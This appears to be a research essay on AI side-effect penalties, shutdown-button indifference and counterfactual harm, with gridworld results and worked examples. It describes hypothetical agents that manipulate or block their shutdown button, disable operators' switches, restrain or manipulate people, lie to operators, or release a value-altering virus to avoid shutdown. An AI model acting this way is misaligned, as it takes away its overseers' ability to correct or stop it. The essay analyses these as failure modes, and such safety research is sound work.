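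Suppose V is 1 while the agent could still have a whole vase, and 0 once the vase is broken. The agent puts the vase on a belt that breaks it two steps later. With γ = 0.9, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9), or 0.19. Doing nothing would have left a value of 1, so the penalty is 0.81. Comparing values only at one step ahead would give a penalty of 0, while comparing them only at nine steps ahead would give 1.

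Rollouts still give the agent no credit for closing the door. Suppose the wind breaks the vase one step after the door opens, unless the agent closes the door first. The rollout value is 0.1 after opening the door and 1 after staying at home, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.9 for opening it. The penalty is the same whatever the agent does next, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing.

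Once the door is open, the default is a broken vase. If the agent goes straight to the shop, the vase breaks, as it would if the agent stood still, so there is no further penalty. If the agent closes the door, the rollout value is 1 instead of 0. A penalty on losses ignores this gain, while a penalty on all changes, such as AUP's, charges for it:

| Plan | Opening the door | Next action | Total |
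| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it open | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Close it, penalty on losses only | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Close it, penalty on losses and gains | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |

Closing the door also takes an extra step, so an agent rewarded for finishing quickly leaves it open under either penalty. The ordinary inaction baseline always compares the house with one in which nobody opened the door. The agent is then penalised for the broken vase at every later step, which gives it a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the ordinary inaction baseline for this reason, although it also makes harmful offsetting possible.

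The assumption that the agent will stop acting causes another problem. As Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can jump in such a simulation but can't prepare to land. They suggest that the simulation could follow the agent's current policy instead. Combined with a penalty on losses only, this would solve the door problem. Opening the door would incur no penalty if the agent's plan included closing it, and a penalty of 0.9 if the plan left it open. But if people switched the agent off before it could close the door as planned, the house would stay open to the wind and the agent would have received no penalty.

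### The gridworld experiments

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested these ideas by training simple reinforcement learning agents on small grids, with every combination of the three baselines and several deviation measures. A hidden score measured whether each agent did what its designers wanted. They reported it on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

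In the sushi environment, the agent earned a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and could get there equally fast with or without taking the sushi. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised using relative reachability or AUP's measure scored 0 because they took the sushi. With either inaction baseline, agents scored close to 1 under every penalty.

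A simpler penalty, the unreachability of the starting state, didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline. The belt made that state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's choices.

In the conveyor-belt vase environment, the agent earned 50 for taking the vase off the belt and had 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and every penalty with a starting-state or stepwise baseline also did well. With the ordinary inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 because the agent put the vase back. Agents without a penalty usually behaved well, so the poor results in both environments came from the penalties.

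Some penalties avoided offsetting even with the ordinary inaction baseline. If relative reachability counts only losses and ignores how long states take to reach, it gives no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because the agent could always put it back. The agent then has nothing to offset. With discounting, the time taken to reach a state counts too. States with a broken vase take slightly longer to reach after the rescue, and the small penalty for this is enough to make the agent return the vase. Penalties that counted gains as well as losses also led to offsetting, though AUP's measure was tested only with discounting.

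The undiscounted version would also remove the reason to kill the cured patient, because a living patient can still die. But if the patient would have died by default, this version wouldn't discourage the agent from killing them, because that would only restore the default.

For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. This makes the failures more convincing, because none of the eight weights prevented them. Choosing the weight this way also makes the successes look somewhat better than they would in practice, where designers can't see the hidden score.

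Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five environments. In "Offset", the agent earned a reward of 1 for rescuing a vase from a belt. In "Interference", a pallet was moving towards a worker, and the agent could block the pallet while heading for its own goal. In "Correction", the designers would switch the agent off unless it disabled the switch. The agent lost 2 points from its hidden score if it returned the vase to the belt, blocked the pallet or disabled the switch.

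| Agent | Correction | Offset | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP, stepwise baseline with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The three versions of AUP differ only in their baseline, so the baseline explains their different results. The starting-state version passed Offset, because putting the vase back would have taken it further from the starting state, but it blocked the pallet. The inaction version let the pallet through but put the vase back. Every agent with a penalty also passed the two remaining environments, which tested for ordinary side effects, while the agent without a penalty failed both.

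Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, but they didn't run that version. The 2018 experiments support part of this prediction, because an agent using relative reachability with a stepwise baseline left the rescued vase alone.

The 2020 experiments tested the future-task reward, which the agent receives for what it could still do later. In a new version of the sushi environment, taking the sushi required a longer path. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent without a baseline took it in every episode, while an agent with the ordinary inaction baseline never did. When a neural network estimated the future-task reward, adding the baseline reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. The baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other environments.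 None of these environments tested offsetting, so the case for closing the door rests on the worked example.

### A proof about interference

The 2020 paper also formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward removed and only the reward for avoiding side effects left, some policy earns more reward than the baseline policy. The agent would then depart from the default for reasons unrelated to its task.

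A world with two states shows how this happens. In the first state the sushi is uneaten, and in the second a customer has eaten it. By default the world moves to the second state and stays there, but the agent can keep it in the first. Suppose the future task is equally likely to be reaching the first state or reaching the second, γ = 0.9, and β is the importance of future tasks. Apart from an amount that both policies receive at the start, the future-task reward is 0.45β if the agent lets the customer eat and 0.855β if it doesn't, so the agent stops the customer from eating.

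With a baseline, the agent gets credit for a future task only when an imaginary second agent, which starts from the baseline state, has completed it too. If the agent needs N steps and the second agent needs N′, the credit is γ raised to the larger of the two. The agent would get γ^N′ by following the baseline, and no policy can earn more credit than that, so the incentive to interfere disappears.

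The proof assumes that nothing happens by chance. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should let this happen in the one case and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other nine. An average over all ten cases gives a 0.1 chance of a broken vase, so the agent can't learn from it which case it is in. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare the agent's effects with what this particular person was going to do, but say it is unclear how to do so outside a simulation.

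This conflicts with the earlier remedy for chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein average over chance events so that an agent isn't penalised for every change it causes in the weather. To respect the person's actions, the comparison has to hold chance events fixed, but then it also counts every hurricane that the agent's movements happened to cause or prevent. A penalty that did both would need a rule for which chance events to average over and which to hold fixed.

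### Counting only the final state

Another approach accepts every kind of offsetting. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, prove that the size of their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. Each step costs γ times the new distance from the baseline minus the old one, so the intermediate distances cancel. With distances d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, the discounted total over T steps is

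(γd₁ − d₀) + γ(γd₂ − d₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γd_T − d_{T−1}) = γᵀd_T − d₀

If the agent starts at the baseline, d₀ is zero and only the final distance remains.

This gives the agent full credit for closing the door. If opening the door adds 1 to the distance and closing it removes 1, the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door and recovers that penalty, adjusted for discounting, when it closes it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent would not recover the penalty.

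For the same reason, the agent incurs no penalty for rescuing the vase and then letting it break, or for curing the patient and then restoring the original odds of death. It also incurs no penalty for harm that leaves no trace in the final state. For example, it could cut off a street's electricity for an hour and then reconnect it, if the distance measure recorded only whether the power was on at the end. A measure that also recorded spoiled food or missed medical treatment would include some of the damage.

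Discounting also lets an agent reduce the penalty without undoing anything, if it can delay the end of its run. With a discount rate of γ = 0.9 and a run of 20 steps, a final distance of 1 adds only about 0.12 to the penalty. Setting γ to 1 removes the incentive to delay in tasks with a fixed end.

Griffin and colleagues report that their penalties prevented side effects in a range of gridworlds while allowing agents to complete their tasks. This supports using a final-state penalty when the end of the run is a good time to judge the agent's work. It doesn't answer the objection about the patient, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between reversing a cure and closing a door.

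### Holding other people to the baseline

An agent can also reduce its penalty by controlling what people do. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, named this problem in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), where he called an agent "clingy" if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops people from causing them.

The post proposed a method called whitelisting, in which designers show the agent examples of acceptable changes and penalise all others. The agent tracks its beliefs about what each object is, and receives a penalty when probability moves between types in a way the examples don't allow, such as from "vase" to "broken vase". In 100 random gridworlds, an agent with a whitelist finished every level without side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

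But the whitelist penalised the agent for any broken vase, even one that somebody else broke, so the agent had a reason to keep people away from vases. TurnTrout warned that the easiest solution for such an agent might be to put the relevant objects in "some kind of protected stasis" and then do its task around them.

An agent with an inaction baseline isn't penalised for changes that people would have made anyway, but it is still penalised for how they react to its actions. Suppose the patient lives, returns to work and has children. In the baseline, the patient probably died, so everything the patient does adds to the difference between the actual world and the baseline. Even an agent that had no way to kill the patient could lower its penalty by keeping the patient in bed.

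The stepwise baseline reduces this incentive. Once the agent has cured the patient, a living patient is part of the baseline, and the agent isn't penalised for what the patient later decides to do. But the agent can then cause harm through other people, for example by persuading someone to break the vase. By the time they broke it, the baseline would include the broken vase. Rollouts would detect this only if the agent's model predicted the person's response. The agent has a reason to restrain people if it is penalised for their reactions, and a reason to manipulate them if it isn't. To avoid both, designers would have to specify which kinds of influence are acceptable.

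Arbital gives more extreme examples. An AI might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to its expected state, or build a system to control the weather so that its later actions don't disturb the atmosphere again. Such projects would be enormous changes, so a good measure ought to penalise them heavily. They become attractive to the AI if the measure counts the disturbances they prevent but gives too little weight to the changes needed to carry them out.

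*Low impact versus low side effects* describes how an AI could do harm even with a baseline of good outcomes, such as worlds without cancer or terrible side effects. If the AI can't reach any of these worlds, it has to choose between ways of falling short. Taking control of everyone's brains might bring most variables closer to the baseline while moving only a few further away. The baseline describes what people want but doesn't rank departures from it by how bad they are.

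### Paying for the completed state

Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. They would keep the ordinary inaction baseline, so that the agent still has a reason to close the door, but reward the agent for every state in which the task is complete. In the conveyor-belt example, the agent would receive 1 at every step while the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for taking it off the belt. Putting the vase back would then end the reward. They think this is reasonable to ask of designers, who already have to specify what the agent should achieve, though not everything it should avoid.

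In the patient example, suppose the agent earns r for each month that the patient is alive and loses μ times the change in the probability of being alive that month. Leaving the cured patient alone is worth 0.9r − 0.8μ a month on average, and restoring the original odds is worth 0.1r, so the agent leaves the patient alone if r is greater than μ.

The designers also have to reward the right state. If they reward the absence of a tumour instead of the patient's survival, the agent can remove the tumour, restore the patient's original odds of death and still collect the reward. The designers can use the reward to protect the task's purpose only if they can state that purpose.

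Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. One is that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Suppose a second cure raises the chance of survival from 0.90 to 0.95 but adds 0.30 to the probability of poisoning a well, and the penalty adds the two changes together. The second cure is worth 0.95r − 1.15μ a month, so the agent prefers it once r exceeds 7μ. Designers therefore have a wide range, from μ to 7μ, in which r prevents offsetting without leading the agent to choose the second cure. If that cure added only 0.01 to the probability of poisoning the well, the upper limit would fall to 1.2μ.

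Some tasks also have no completed state. A robot that directs traffic or answers questions earns its reward bit by bit, so designers can't reward it for keeping the task finished. And an agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing its task has a new reason to avoid shutdown, whereas under the original scheme it had nothing more to earn once it had rescued the vase.

When rewards are rare, another option is to move the baseline to the last state in which the agent received one. After the rescue, the baseline then contains a rescued vase, and the agent has no reason to put it back. An agent on its way to the shop would still have a reason to close the door, because it gets its reward only when it arrives. But if it reached the shop before the wind broke the vase, the open door would become part of the new baseline, and the agent would receive no penalty for the damage. If rewards came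 at every step, this baseline would be almost the same as the stepwise one.

### Protecting the task's consequences

Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. The designers mark the goal in the graph, and the agent may not interfere with the goal's "children", which are its direct effects. The agent may still offset other effects.

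In the conveyor-belt example, an arrow runs from "vase off the belt" to "vase intact", so the agent isn't allowed to undo the rescue. In the door example, the goal is to be at the shop. The open door helps the agent reach the goal but isn't an effect of reaching it, so the agent is allowed to close the door. The graph therefore gives the right answer in both cases. The starting-state baseline does too, but it encourages interference. The ordinary and stepwise inaction baselines each get at least one case wrong.

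It also improves on a simpler rule that exempts everything that follows from completing the task. A counterexample from Arbital is an AI that paints cars pink using self-copying machines. The machines' spread and people noticing the colour both follow from the painting, so the simpler rule would allow both. A sufficiently detailed graph can separate them, because the choice of paint causes both the colour and the spread of the machines, but the colour doesn't cause the spread. If the goal is only that the cars are pink, the spread isn't one of the goal's children in the graph.

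The graph fails when achieving the goal causes harm. In Arbital's example, an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant. If the shutdown releases radioactivity, the release is a child of the goal, and the rule would stop the AI from preventing it. Operators would want the AI to prevent the release even if most ways of shutting down the plant led to some release.

How far the protection extends also matters. If it covers only direct effects, an agent could leave the cure alone but interfere with the patient's later life. If it covers every later effect, the agent may have to leave alone much of what happens afterwards, including harm it could easily prevent. Lindner and colleagues limit their proposal to tasks with a definite goal state and leave other tasks open. They suggest causal influence diagrams, which add decisions and rewards to a causal graph, as a possible framework. The designers or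 the agent would also need an accurate graph, which is much harder to draw for a hospital than for a conveyor belt.

Arbital describes a more modest use of human judgement, in which operators approve a limited number of further effects for each task. For a cancer cure, they might allow people to feel healthier, live longer and use more resources, and have the agent minimise all other effects. This would remove the agent's reason to kill survivors, but only because someone had thought to include their survival among the approved effects.

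## Whether unchanged probabilities mean nothing has changed

An agent that cures patients and then kills most of them restores the original odds of death. An agent can also do harm without ever changing the odds. Suppose a lorry carries a hundred vases, each with a different owner, and the jolting breaks ten of them at random. If an agent repacks the lorry, each vase still has a one in ten chance of breaking, but the ten that break are not the same ten, so some owners lose vases that would otherwise have survived.

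Every vase has the same 0.10 chance of breaking after the agent acts as it had before, and each possible set of ten is also equally likely to break. A penalty on changes in the distribution is therefore zero, even if the designers list every vase as a separate variable. Yet ten owners have lost vases that would otherwise have survived, and ten others have kept vases that would have broken.

### Separate and joint distributions

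A distribution penalty compares the separate distributions with and without the agent. The joint distribution gives the probability of each pair, meaning what happens together with what would have happened. Three joint distributions for a single vase all fit the lorry's separate figures:

| | Same ten break | Different ten break | Unrelated draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact either way | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
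| Broken only with the agent | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Broken only without the agent | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Broken either way | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The separate distributions limit the joint distribution but don't determine it. If a vase breaks with probability p when the agent acts and q when it doesn't, the probability that it breaks only when the agent acts is at least p − q (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and 1 − q. This probability is between 0.28 and 0.38 for the parcel robot's fast route, and between 0 and 0.10 for the careful route. The penalty that counted only the vase was zero for the careful route, but up to one delivery in ten could break a vase that would otherwise have survived.

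Some people may not mind if the agent changes which vases break, as long as the probability of breakage stays the same. If nobody can tell in advance which vases will break, each owner faces the same risk under either packing and has no reason to object beforehand. This defence works for a random reshuffle, but it fails when the agent knows enough to choose which cases to change, because it can then choose the changes that suit its goals.

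### Trammelling

Suppose an agent prefers a profitable long run (A+) to an unprofitable one (A−), and has no preference between either of them and early shutdown (B). If it leaves its shutdown button alone, the probabilities are 10% A+, 40% A− and 50% B. It could instead press the button in some circumstances that would lead to A−, and block the button in some where a long run would be profitable:

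| Probability of the circumstances | Button left alone | Button manipulated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | A+ | A+ |
| 0.10 | A− | A− |
| 0.30 | A− | B |
| 0.30 | B | A+ |
| 0.20 | B | B |

The probabilities are now 40% A+, 10% A− and 50% B. Shutdown is exactly as likely as before, although the agent has overridden its operators in 60% of cases.

Sami Petersen coined the term "trammelling" for the way agents with incomplete preferences can come to act as if their preferences were complete. John Wentworth's *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* applies the term to the shutdown button. The agent prefers A+ to A− but has no preference between B and either of them, so it won't give anything up to turn A− into B, or B into A+. But it can commit in advance to making both swaps in the right proportions, which together turn A− into A+.

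An agent that follows stochastic dominance, a widely accepted principle of rational choice, will manipulate the button if it gives up nothing by doing so. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) discuss the principle in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Roughly, it requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every outcome, the first gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Manipulating the button raises the chance of A+ from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves the chances of a long run (of either kind) and of shutdown at 0.5 each.

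A commenter on Wentworth's post asked why this matters if the button is just as likely to be pressed. Another replied that operators want to choose when to press it. Pressing it when they don't want it pressed and blocking it when they do are both bad, and one doesn't make up for the other.

Designers could detect this manipulation by recording the operators' wishes as well as the button's state. If the operators would otherwise press the button exactly when they wanted to, the manipulation lowers the chance that its state matches their wishes from 1 to 0.4, and a penalty that included both variables would not be zero. If pure chance decides which vases break, there is no similar variable to add.

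Wentworth suspects that the solution involves causality: the agent would avoid causing switches between shutdown and continued running, even when the frequency of each stays the same. But it can be hard to say what counts as causing a switch. One commenter imagined an AI that makes money for its owner by persuading the government to pay a stipend to everyone who runs such an AI. The stipend might be legitimate income or a bribe to keep the AI running. Another commenter suggested examining the AI's reasoning to see whether it had counted the effect on the shutdown button in the plan's favour.

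### Petersen's and Thornley's replies

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent may choose any plan it now finds acceptable, unless at an earlier point it strictly preferred another plan that it also finds acceptable now. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even though its preferences stay incomplete.

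The rule might still make the agent behave as if it had completed its preferences. Petersen tests for this by asking whether repeated choices shrink the set of options that the agent may choose. He argues that they don't if the agent knows what choices lie ahead. His example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either.

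Petersen gives formal results for agents that are unaware of some later choices, in cases without chance events. No trammelling occurs if those choices bring no new options. If they do, limited trammelling is possible. If the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes, then under conditions that include transitive preferences, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. For example, if it compares runs only when they have the same length, the most profitable run of each length stays acceptable.

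Wentworth objected that this redefines the problem, because he cares about what the agent does to the button and not about which plans it could have chosen. In his view, an agent following DSM does all its trammelling at the start. It picks a plan in which the button is pressed or one in which it isn't, then acts as if its preferences were complete, even preventing its operators from changing the result.

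Petersen replied that the freedom to choose matters because it shows that the agent has no reason to move probability from one acceptable option to another. He agreed that this isn't enough for safe shutdown, and said that Thornley's other conditions must supply what is missing. He had not yet worked out how an agent that met all of them would behave.

Another commenter described an agent that holds A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+, which is better than A. An agent that plans ahead will choose B over A at the first step, although it has no preference between them, because it can then trade B for A+. Petersen answered that the agent may still end with either B or A+. Both are right about this example, but if B means that the button is pressed, the agent has a reason to press it.

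Petersen's results don't rule out the manipulation in the table. An agent that preferred the second lottery would find leaving the button alone unacceptable under DSM, because a better plan was available. The rule protects the agent from what it counts as losses, and it would count leaving the button alone as one.

Thornley replied, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that his agent already prefers allowing shutdown to resisting it, because resistance uses up resources. He argued that trammelling can create a preference where there was none but can't reverse an existing one. The agent could be trammelled into resisting only if it first chose between one particular short run and one particular long run, giving other lengths no chance, and later decided that other lengths were possible. He expected competent agents not to revise their beliefs this way, but said that the argument was new and that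 he wasn't yet confident in it.

A commenter summarised the reply by writing B− for a shutdown that follows some costly resistance. The agent can't get 40% A+, 10% A− and 50% B. It can only get 40% A+, 10% A− and 50% B−, which isn't better in every respect. The commenter then raised several doubts:

- Resistance may cost nothing before the first possible shutdown. An AI working on a long-term plan loses nothing today if it diverts some computing power from the plan to the button, and an AI with idle capacity loses nothing at all.
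- Lying to the operators may be cheaper than gathering true data, and letting a faulty button fail may be cheaper than repairing it.
- The agent isn't forbidden to trammel. It merely lacks a decisive reason to do so.
- A missing preference would have to be exact to withstand a tiny loss in one class and a huge gain in the other, whereas training gives approximate results.

The point about permission matters most for an agent that adds up its utilities across run lengths, as Thornley's stronger condition requires. Suppose A+ earns $5 and A− earns $2. Manipulating the button raises the average for long runs from $2.60 to $4.40. If the agent gives short and long runs equal weight, it will pay up to $0.90 in each to manipulate the button. Thornley's argument covers trammelling through a series of separate choices, but this agent gains by committing itself before it knows its circumstances. The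 same weakness led his neutral agent to build a helper robot, but here the chance of shutdown doesn't change.

Wentworth later said he was reasonably optimistic about overcoming these problems, but that choosing a new decision rule wouldn't automatically solve them. An agent's behaviour has to show a lasting lack of preference about the button, whatever rule it uses internally. Thorstad notes that some natural replies to Thornley's theorem about the button drop the assumption that the agent doesn't mind having tampered with the button. An agent that did mind would have a reason not to trammel, because it would treat the operators pressing the button and the agent pressing it as different outcomes, with different probabilities.

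### Northland and Southland

Designers might want an agent that is indifferent to an event but otherwise pursues its goals well. A short proof shows that two natural ways of stating these wishes conflict.

Northland and Southland are at war, and exactly one will win. An agent can profit by betting on the result, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins. It must send its bet by courier to one of the countries. The courier is a persuasive pacifist who urges the king of the country he visits to surrender, so that country wins with probability only 0.1. A winning bet pays 1, and the courier charges 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

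| Action | Courier goes to | Bet on | Chance that Northland wins | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NN | Northland | Northland | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| NS | Northland | Southland | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| SS | Southland | Southland | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| SN | Southland | Northland | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

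The "sane pure bets" condition covers actions that give the event the same probability. The agent must prefer whichever has the higher expected utility. The "weak indifference" condition covers actions where one is better if the event happens and also better if it doesn't. The agent must prefer that one, however the actions change the event's probability. This stops it from paying to influence the event, and Thornley's neutrality has the same form. Applied to the four actions, the conditions give a circle:

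1. NS is better than NN, because Northland's chance is 0.1 either way and 0.8 is more than 0.1 (sane pure bets).
2. SS is better than NS, because it pays 0.1 more whoever wins (weak indifference).
3. SN is better than SS, because Northland's chance is 0.9 either way and 0.8 is more than 0.1 (sane pure bets).
4. NN is better than SN, because it pays 0.1 more whoever wins (weak indifference).

No agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without circular preferences. The same construction works for any utility function that distinguishes at least two outcomes.

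An expected utility maximiser violates weak indifference. It picks NS or SN and pays the courier's fee, although for each of these another action would pay more whoever won. An agent that ignores the probability of the event violates sane pure bets. If it adds the payoffs in the two cases, NN and SS score 1.0 while NS and SN score 0.8, so it picks NN or SS. It then earns 0.1 on average, although it could earn 0.8 by changing the bet and leaving the courier's route alone.

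The same thing happens with shutdown. A neutral agent that gives short and long runs equal weight would accept a bet that pays $1.01 if it keeps running and costs $1 if it is shut down early. It would accept even if early shutdown were 99% likely, for an expected loss of about $0.98. Armstrong's compensated agent, which gives short runs no weight, would accept a bet that loses a million paperclips if it is shut down early and gains one if it keeps running.

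### Whether the two conditions are desirable

One objection to weak indifference is that shutdown can be a sign that things are going badly. Thornley's thieving agent was weakly indifferent, but its operators would have preferred it to treat a 99% chance of shutdown as evidence that it should not steal.

The sane pure bets condition fails in a more revealing way. Suppose an AI has the task of using medicine to make people more intelligent. It could run careful trials and show people the results at each stage. Or it could release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and also rewrites people's values, so that they love the AI and never want to shut it down. Suppose also that the chance of anyone pressing the button is about zero in both cases. The virus gives the AI more utility, so the condition requires it to prefer the virus.

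The two plans give shutdown the same probability for different reasons. After the trials, people could press the button but see no reason to, while after the virus they can no longer want to. A condition that applies whenever two probabilities are equal doesn't distinguish these cases, just as a distribution penalty is the same whichever ten owners lost their vases.

Another proposal is to make the AI care only about what happens while its switch is on, since it shouldn't make elaborate plans for after shutdown. This breaks the symmetry between Northland and Southland, which also breaks the circle. But such an agent would bet at any odds that its switch stays on, so it still gives up sane pure bets.

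Another objection is that the agent could randomise. If it tosses a fair coin between NS and SN, its expected payoff is still 0.8, and Northland's chance of winning is 0.5. The agent's average payoff is also 0.8 whoever wins. Neither condition ranks any of the four original actions above this mixture, so an agent that can randomise can safely choose it. But the preferences among the four actions remain circular, and an agent that can't randomise still has no consistent choice.

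The mixture also escapes by trammelling. If each country would otherwise have had an even chance of winning, the overall odds haven't changed, but in every war the courier has moved each country's chance to 0.1 or 0.9. In at least 40% of wars, a different country wins than would have won otherwise. The agent wins most of its bets because it sends the courier to weaken the country it has bet against.

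The proof shows that designers have to give up at least one of the conditions, not that safe shutdown is impossible. They can try to do this in limited ways whose drawbacks they understand. The virus example suggests that they should also look at how an action produces its probabilities.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but the joint distributions differ:

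| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives, and would have lived untreated | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Lives, but would have died untreated | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dies, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues, because it never kills a patient who would have lived.

Let u be the person's utility, y the outcome that occurred and y* an outcome that might have occurred if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm done by action a is

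h(a, y) = sum over y* of P(y* under the default | a, y) × max(u(y*) − u(y), 0)

Benefit is defined in the same way, with the two utilities swapped. In the full definition, utility can also depend on the action and the person's circumstances. With a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0 and expected benefit of 0.3, while Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1 and expected benefit of 0.4.

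Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Here the difference is 0.3 for both treatments. An expected utility maximiser will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". Treatment 2 is then worth 0.8 − 0.1λ and Treatment 1 is still worth 0.8, so the agent prefers Treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

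In the lorry example, the same definition gives an expected harm of 0.10 per vase if a different ten break, and zero if the same ten break. It also gives no reason to restore a cured patient's original odds of death, because the penalty covers only losses. Using the earlier figures for the patient, and assuming the cure never kills anyone who would have recovered without it, the cure alone is worth 0.9. Curing patients and then killing eight in nine survivors at random is worth 0.1 − 0.089λ, which is worse for every λ.

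But the harm term doesn't always count such a killing. An agent that knew which patients the cure had saved could kill only those patients, and none would be worse off than if they had gone untreated. Only the utility term, which values their survival, would count against the killings. Choosing "cure and then leave alone" as the default would make each killing a harm. Richens and colleagues allow any action or policy as the default, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice, so designers still have to choose one.

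*Counterfactual harm* also compares this penalty with ordinary risk aversion. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, which would turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An agent that penalises variance never makes the trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is strong enough. It treats losses the market would have caused anyway as just as bad as losses it causes itself. The harm-averse agent never lowers Alice's expected return, and if λ is large enough it makes the trade, which can only help her.

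### Objectives that ignore what would have happened

Designers might hope to avoid counterfactuals by giving deaths after Treatment 2 a lower score. Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it is the expected value of a score that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Expected utility is factual, and so is a reward learned from human feedback if it depends only on those three things.

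They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Their main theorem assumes that the person's utility depends on outcomes to some extent. Roughly, for the default action and two others, the best result of each must be better than the worst result of the others. Under this assumption, for any factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes a policy that maximises the objective take a strictly harmful action. Retraining the agent on the same objective in the changed environment doesn't prevent this.

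Suppose the designers subtract 0.5 for each death after Treatment 2. Treatment 2 then scores 0.7, so the agent correctly chooses Treatment 1, which scores 0.8. Now suppose the treatments swap mechanisms, so that Treatment 1 kills 20% of patients while Treatment 2 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Both recovery rates are still 80%, so the scores don't change. The agent still chooses Treatment 1, which now kills patients who would have lived. If the designers penalised the calculated harm instead, the agent would switch to Treatment 2.

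Richens and colleagues take an example from a published model that predicts how much each daily dose of the drug aripiprazole reduces symptoms. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg, and with λ = 100 the preferred dose fell to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose could reduce expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. An agent that penalised variance also chose lower doses at first. But if the environment changed so that untreated patients varied more than treated ones, it chose a dose that did more harm and less good than the one with the best average effect.

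The theorem proves that a harmful change exists for every factual objective, but not that such a change is likely. It also doesn't rule out designers noticing the change and rewriting the objective. But in the case of the swapped treatments, designers couldn't tell from the recovery rates that anything had changed.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) instead adds a default utility to a causal model, so that harm depends on both what caused the outcome and whether it falls below a standard. An account based on causes can count killing a patient who would have died anyway as harm, which a simple comparison with the default can't. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition gives some counterintuitive results and is too hard to compute except in small models. For more complicated cases, they offer a version of their own measure that depends on the causal path from the action to the outcome.

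### The cost of knowing what would have happened

Nobody can observe the joint distribution directly, because each patient either receives a treatment or doesn't. A trial shows how many treated and untreated patients die, but not which treated patients would have lived without treatment. A trial of either treatment would find 20% mortality with it and 50% without it. By the same limits as for the vases, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

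Richens and colleagues get a single figure by using a structural causal model, which calculates each variable from its direct causes and a random term. They infer the likely values of the random terms from what happened, then keep those values, replace the action with the default, and recalculate the outcome. Two models can fit the results of every possible trial and still give different outcomes at this last step, so the estimate of harm depends on assumptions that can't be tested with trials.

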